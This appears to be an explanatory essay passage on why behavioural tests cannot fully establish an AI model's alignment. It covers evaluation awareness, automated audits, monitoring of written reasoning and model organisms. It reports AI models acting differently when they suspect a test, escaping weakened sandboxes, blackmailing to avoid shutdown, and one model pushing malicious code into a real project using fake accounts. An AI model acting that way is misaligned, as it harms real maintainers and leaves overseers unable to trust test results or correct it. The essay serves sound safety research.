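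Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. In 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge. In the layouts that represent real use, the guardrails are there only half of the time. One policy always avoids the lava. The other takes the safe path if it detects enough guardrails and a risky shortcut if it doesn't. In 100,000 runs of each policy in each setting, the failure rates were:

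| Policy | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids it only near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second policy did slightly better in the tests by chance, but apparently failed almost every time the guardrails were missing. A handful of layouts without guardrails would have exposed this failure, but another million with them would not have. A tester who knows which cue matters can therefore change the test conditions, but nobody has a list of the cues a language model might use.

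The first assumption holds for every test, but it does not rule out estimating how often a model fails. If testers drew their conversations at random from real use, and the model could not tell tests from real use, the 0.3% bound would apply to real use too. The theorem would still rule out identifying the model's policy, which is harder than estimating how often it fails.

The second assumption is realistic for current models. Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained a small language model to behave differently when its instructions announced an evaluation. This partly answers the objection that training favours simple policies over ones that secretly change their behaviour under certain conditions. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a model, but not how often they would do so when a developer is trying to make a model behave well.

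The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, because a tester can't distinguish two policies that agree in every test. Similarly, a driving examiner can't identify a learner who drives carefully only when an examiner is in the car. Examiners accept this because they know a good deal about people and think such learners are rare enough. The theorem shows that a policy that behaves well only in tests is possible, but a developer needs to know how probable it is. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that good behaviour implies deception or that tests are useless.

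Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about human values goes further, because it applies even to an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. A company could accept that limit, since few customers would mind not knowing a model's values if it behaved well in every situation. Santos-Grueiro's theorem matters to the company because nobody observes a model in every situation.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in use can depart from behaviour in tests:

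difference ≤ √(2 × *I*)

Here *I* measures how much information the model's observations give about whether it is in a test. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and the model's best guess about which it is in would be right 55% of the time. In the simplest case, *I* is then about 0.005, and the rate of any behaviour can differ between tests and real use by at most ten percentage points. Making tests realistic therefore has a provable benefit, but ten points is much larger than a bound of 0.3%. Keeping the difference below 0.3 points would require the model's best guess to be right at most 50.15% of the time.

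### When a model suspects a test

Current models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because it might suspect a test just as often in real conversations.

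Anthropic has tried to measure whether such suspicions affect what a model does. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readouts contain no sign of evaluation awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or unconnected to the model's actions, and scores of 6 or more mean the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

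As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much these choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The size and direction of the effect could matter a lot. Suppose a model has a clean record in 1,000 independent audits. If a cautious tester ignores the 43% in which awareness shaped a choice, 570 audits remain and the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. If the tester ignores 96%, only 40 remain and the bound is 7.2%. Both calculations leave out useful evidence, because a model that notices a test may still behave as it would in use.

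Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

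*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model thought that nothing real was at stake. The incident supports this, since the model was wrong and the people were real. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens the evidence from good behaviour more than the evidence from bad behaviour.

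Newer Claude models did better when UK AISI repeated the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

The same question arises for Siren, a test that O'Rahilly and Kaviani designed at Anthropic and describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026). A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can use. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful for the task outside it. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misuse what they find much less often than earlier models did. These rates don't measure how often models would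 reach outside in real work, because the designers made the scenarios tempting.

### How an automated audit produces a score

Siren tests for one kind of misconduct. For an overall assessment, developers use automated audits. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, describes the method used at Anthropic, where Jan Leike leads the Alignment Science team:

1. A researcher gives an auditing agent a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people.
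2. The auditing agent interacts with the target model and tries to make it misbehave.
3. A separate model reads the transcript and judges the target's conduct.

The researchers then combine the verdicts from many transcripts. Suppose the judge rates misconduct from 1 to 10 and gives five transcripts scores of 1, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The misconduct rate is 40% if the researchers count scores of 6 or more as misconduct, but 60% if they count scores of 5 or more.

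An audit is a subjective evaluation with a model as the judge, so it has the usual problems of model judges. The results also depend on the auditing agent, because a low rate of misconduct could mean that the target behaves well or that the agent isn't good at provoking misconduct. Scores for two models are comparable only if both were tested with the same scenarios, agent and judge. Leike calls the method "very imperfect" but the best measure of alignment available.

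By this measure, models improved quickly during 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike adds that fixed tests and users' impressions showed the same trend. Douglas calls this kind of agreement between methods convergent objectivity.

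Leike also responds to the suspicion that the models had merely learned to spot audits. Anthropic's researchers removed a training dataset that was causing much of Opus 4.5's evaluation awareness, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been producing the good scores, reducing it should have made the scores worse. Leike concludes that awareness has some effect, but that the effect is small compared with the progress. He doesn't extend this conclusion to other companies' models.

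This is good evidence about Opus 4.5 but weaker evidence about Mythos 5.2, which awareness seems to have influenced more. Leike also reported that "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, had fallen to essentially zero and stayed there. Six months later, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. That was a different kind of failure, so it doesn't contradict Leike's report, but it illustrates that a score of zero on one test is little evidence of how a model will do on another.

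The attack was not wholly unexpected, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's tests had already revealed both faults, which it described in the system cards it publishes with new models, but these findings did not lead the company to prevent the incidents.

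### Observed and actual alignment

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, also thinks that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak (2026) adds that the improvement is too slow for the rising stakes, and that dishonesty and cheating on tasks remain unsolved. In the post's LessWrong discussion, Barak accepted that testers and monitors miss things, so models may look more aligned than they are, but considers this gap bounded.

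The main reason is that current models show little sign of colluding with each other or of scheming, which means covertly pursuing their own goals. Developers can therefore use one model to check another. If a model is merely following its instructions badly, there is no reason to expect a second model to hide its mistakes. Barak acknowledges that if models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

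Several readers objected. One pointed out that companies keep training against whatever misconduct they can observe, so a model will come to look aligned whether or not it is. Another thought it unreasonable to be more than 90% confident that current models are aligned, because everyday users can miss the same faults that testers miss. A third argued that nobody had expected models below human ability to be impossible to align, so good results with them don't address the original worry that current methods will stop working on more capable models.

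Barak's claim seems right about misconduct that is frequent and easy to recognise. If a model lied to one user in ten about things they could check, people would soon find out. Ordinary use doesn't limit the gap nearly as much when misconduct is rare or users can't recognise it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, is mainly concerned about misconduct that people cannot recognise. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned". Testers can still read a transcript and decide whether the model did something wrong, which gives them a ground truth for checking other measurements. If a system is smarter than its overseers, its work may be too complicated for them to follow and its faults too subtle for them to notice, which would leave them unable to establish a ground truth.

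Hubinger adds that the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch because they wrote out their bad reasoning and misbehaved in obviously artificial scenarios. He expects more capable models to hide misalignment better.

Leike agrees about the future, and describes current alignment work as "on easy mode". According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, also agrees, and expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Leike, Barak and Hubinger therefore disagree less about today's models than about what to do next. Leike hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, while people can still check its work, and let it solve the harder problem. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about research that reviewers wrongly approve applies directly to this plan. Barak also doubts the plan, and thinks progress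 will take many rounds of experiments, for which AI is useful but no "magic bullet".

### Evidence from inside the model

Testers can get around part of Santos-Grueiro's theorem by observing more than behaviour, because two policies that produce identical actions may compute them differently, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is the easiest evidence to examine. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* notes that this reasoning can reveal whether a model knows it is being evaluated and behaves differently as a result. But the reasoning is useful only while it reflects what the model is doing. If a developer penalised a model for writing about shortcuts, for instance, the model might learn to stop mentioning them but continue to take them. A tester who read only the reasoning would then overestimate how much the model had improved.

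Written reasoning may become less useful even without such mistakes. UK AISI reports that the latest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, says that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

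Researchers can also read a model's internal states, as Anthropic does to detect evaluation awareness. Hubinger argues that this evidence should hold up better than behaviour as models improve. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly in a test, but it isn't clear that it can better avoid thinking about the test. It is hard, though, to establish what an internal signal means. Santos-Grueiro recommends internal evidence but doesn't claim that current tools are good enough to provide guarantees.

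Researchers can check the tools by deliberately building models with known faults, called model organisms, and seeing whether an audit finds the faults. Suppose an audit finds 80% of planted faults and never raises a false alarm, and a developer thinks before the audit that a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2%. This assumes natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If the audit would find only 20% of natural faults, the chance falls only to about 8%.

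### From the model to its use

Developers can also examine records of what their models have done outside planned tests. Hubinger recommends testing models on real internal usage data, such as the requests that a company's own researchers make. Such tests are harder for models to recognise than invented scenarios, but Hubinger expects models to detect them eventually, because past data differs systematically from what a model will meet in future.

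Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew of and no others of similar severity. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four.

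The search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The relevant rate is break-ins per opportunity, which is much higher and which the search didn't measure. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests from one supplier, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

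Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe hidden misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere, citing experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process and the alignment tests. For hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. This difference makes sense because a model misaligned everywhere should fail many kinds of tests, whereas one misaligned only in rare contexts could pass them all. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

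OpenAI also combines fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring of internal use and auditing agents, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises an article in The Decoder. Monitoring looks for misconduct as it happens, so nobody has to predict what a model will do. But many of the techniques are new, and UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers know little about how well they work.

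Even perfect knowledge of a model would not be enough to predict how a product built on it behaves, because the product also includes instructions, tools and controls. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. The same model can therefore have very different failure rates in two companies' products.

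A May 2026 audit of sixteen alignment benchmarks makes this point about alignment claims in general. The audit distinguishes four levels of evidence, about a model, a single response, an interaction with a user, and a system in use, and argues that a claim should not go beyond the level of its evidence. None of the sixteen benchmarks tested whether a system helps users verify what it tells them, and hardly any tested whether users can steer it as it works. Tau-bench was one of the few that involved extended interaction.

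The paper also reports an experiment with three leading models in four setups, one of which included instructions meant to help users check the answers. Those instructions raised one model's score for such help to the maximum but didn't change another's. The experiment produced 180 transcripts, about 15 for each combination of model and setup, which is too few to show how common such differences are. But a company can't assume that the same safeguard will work on two different models, so it would have to test each product in the form its customers will use.
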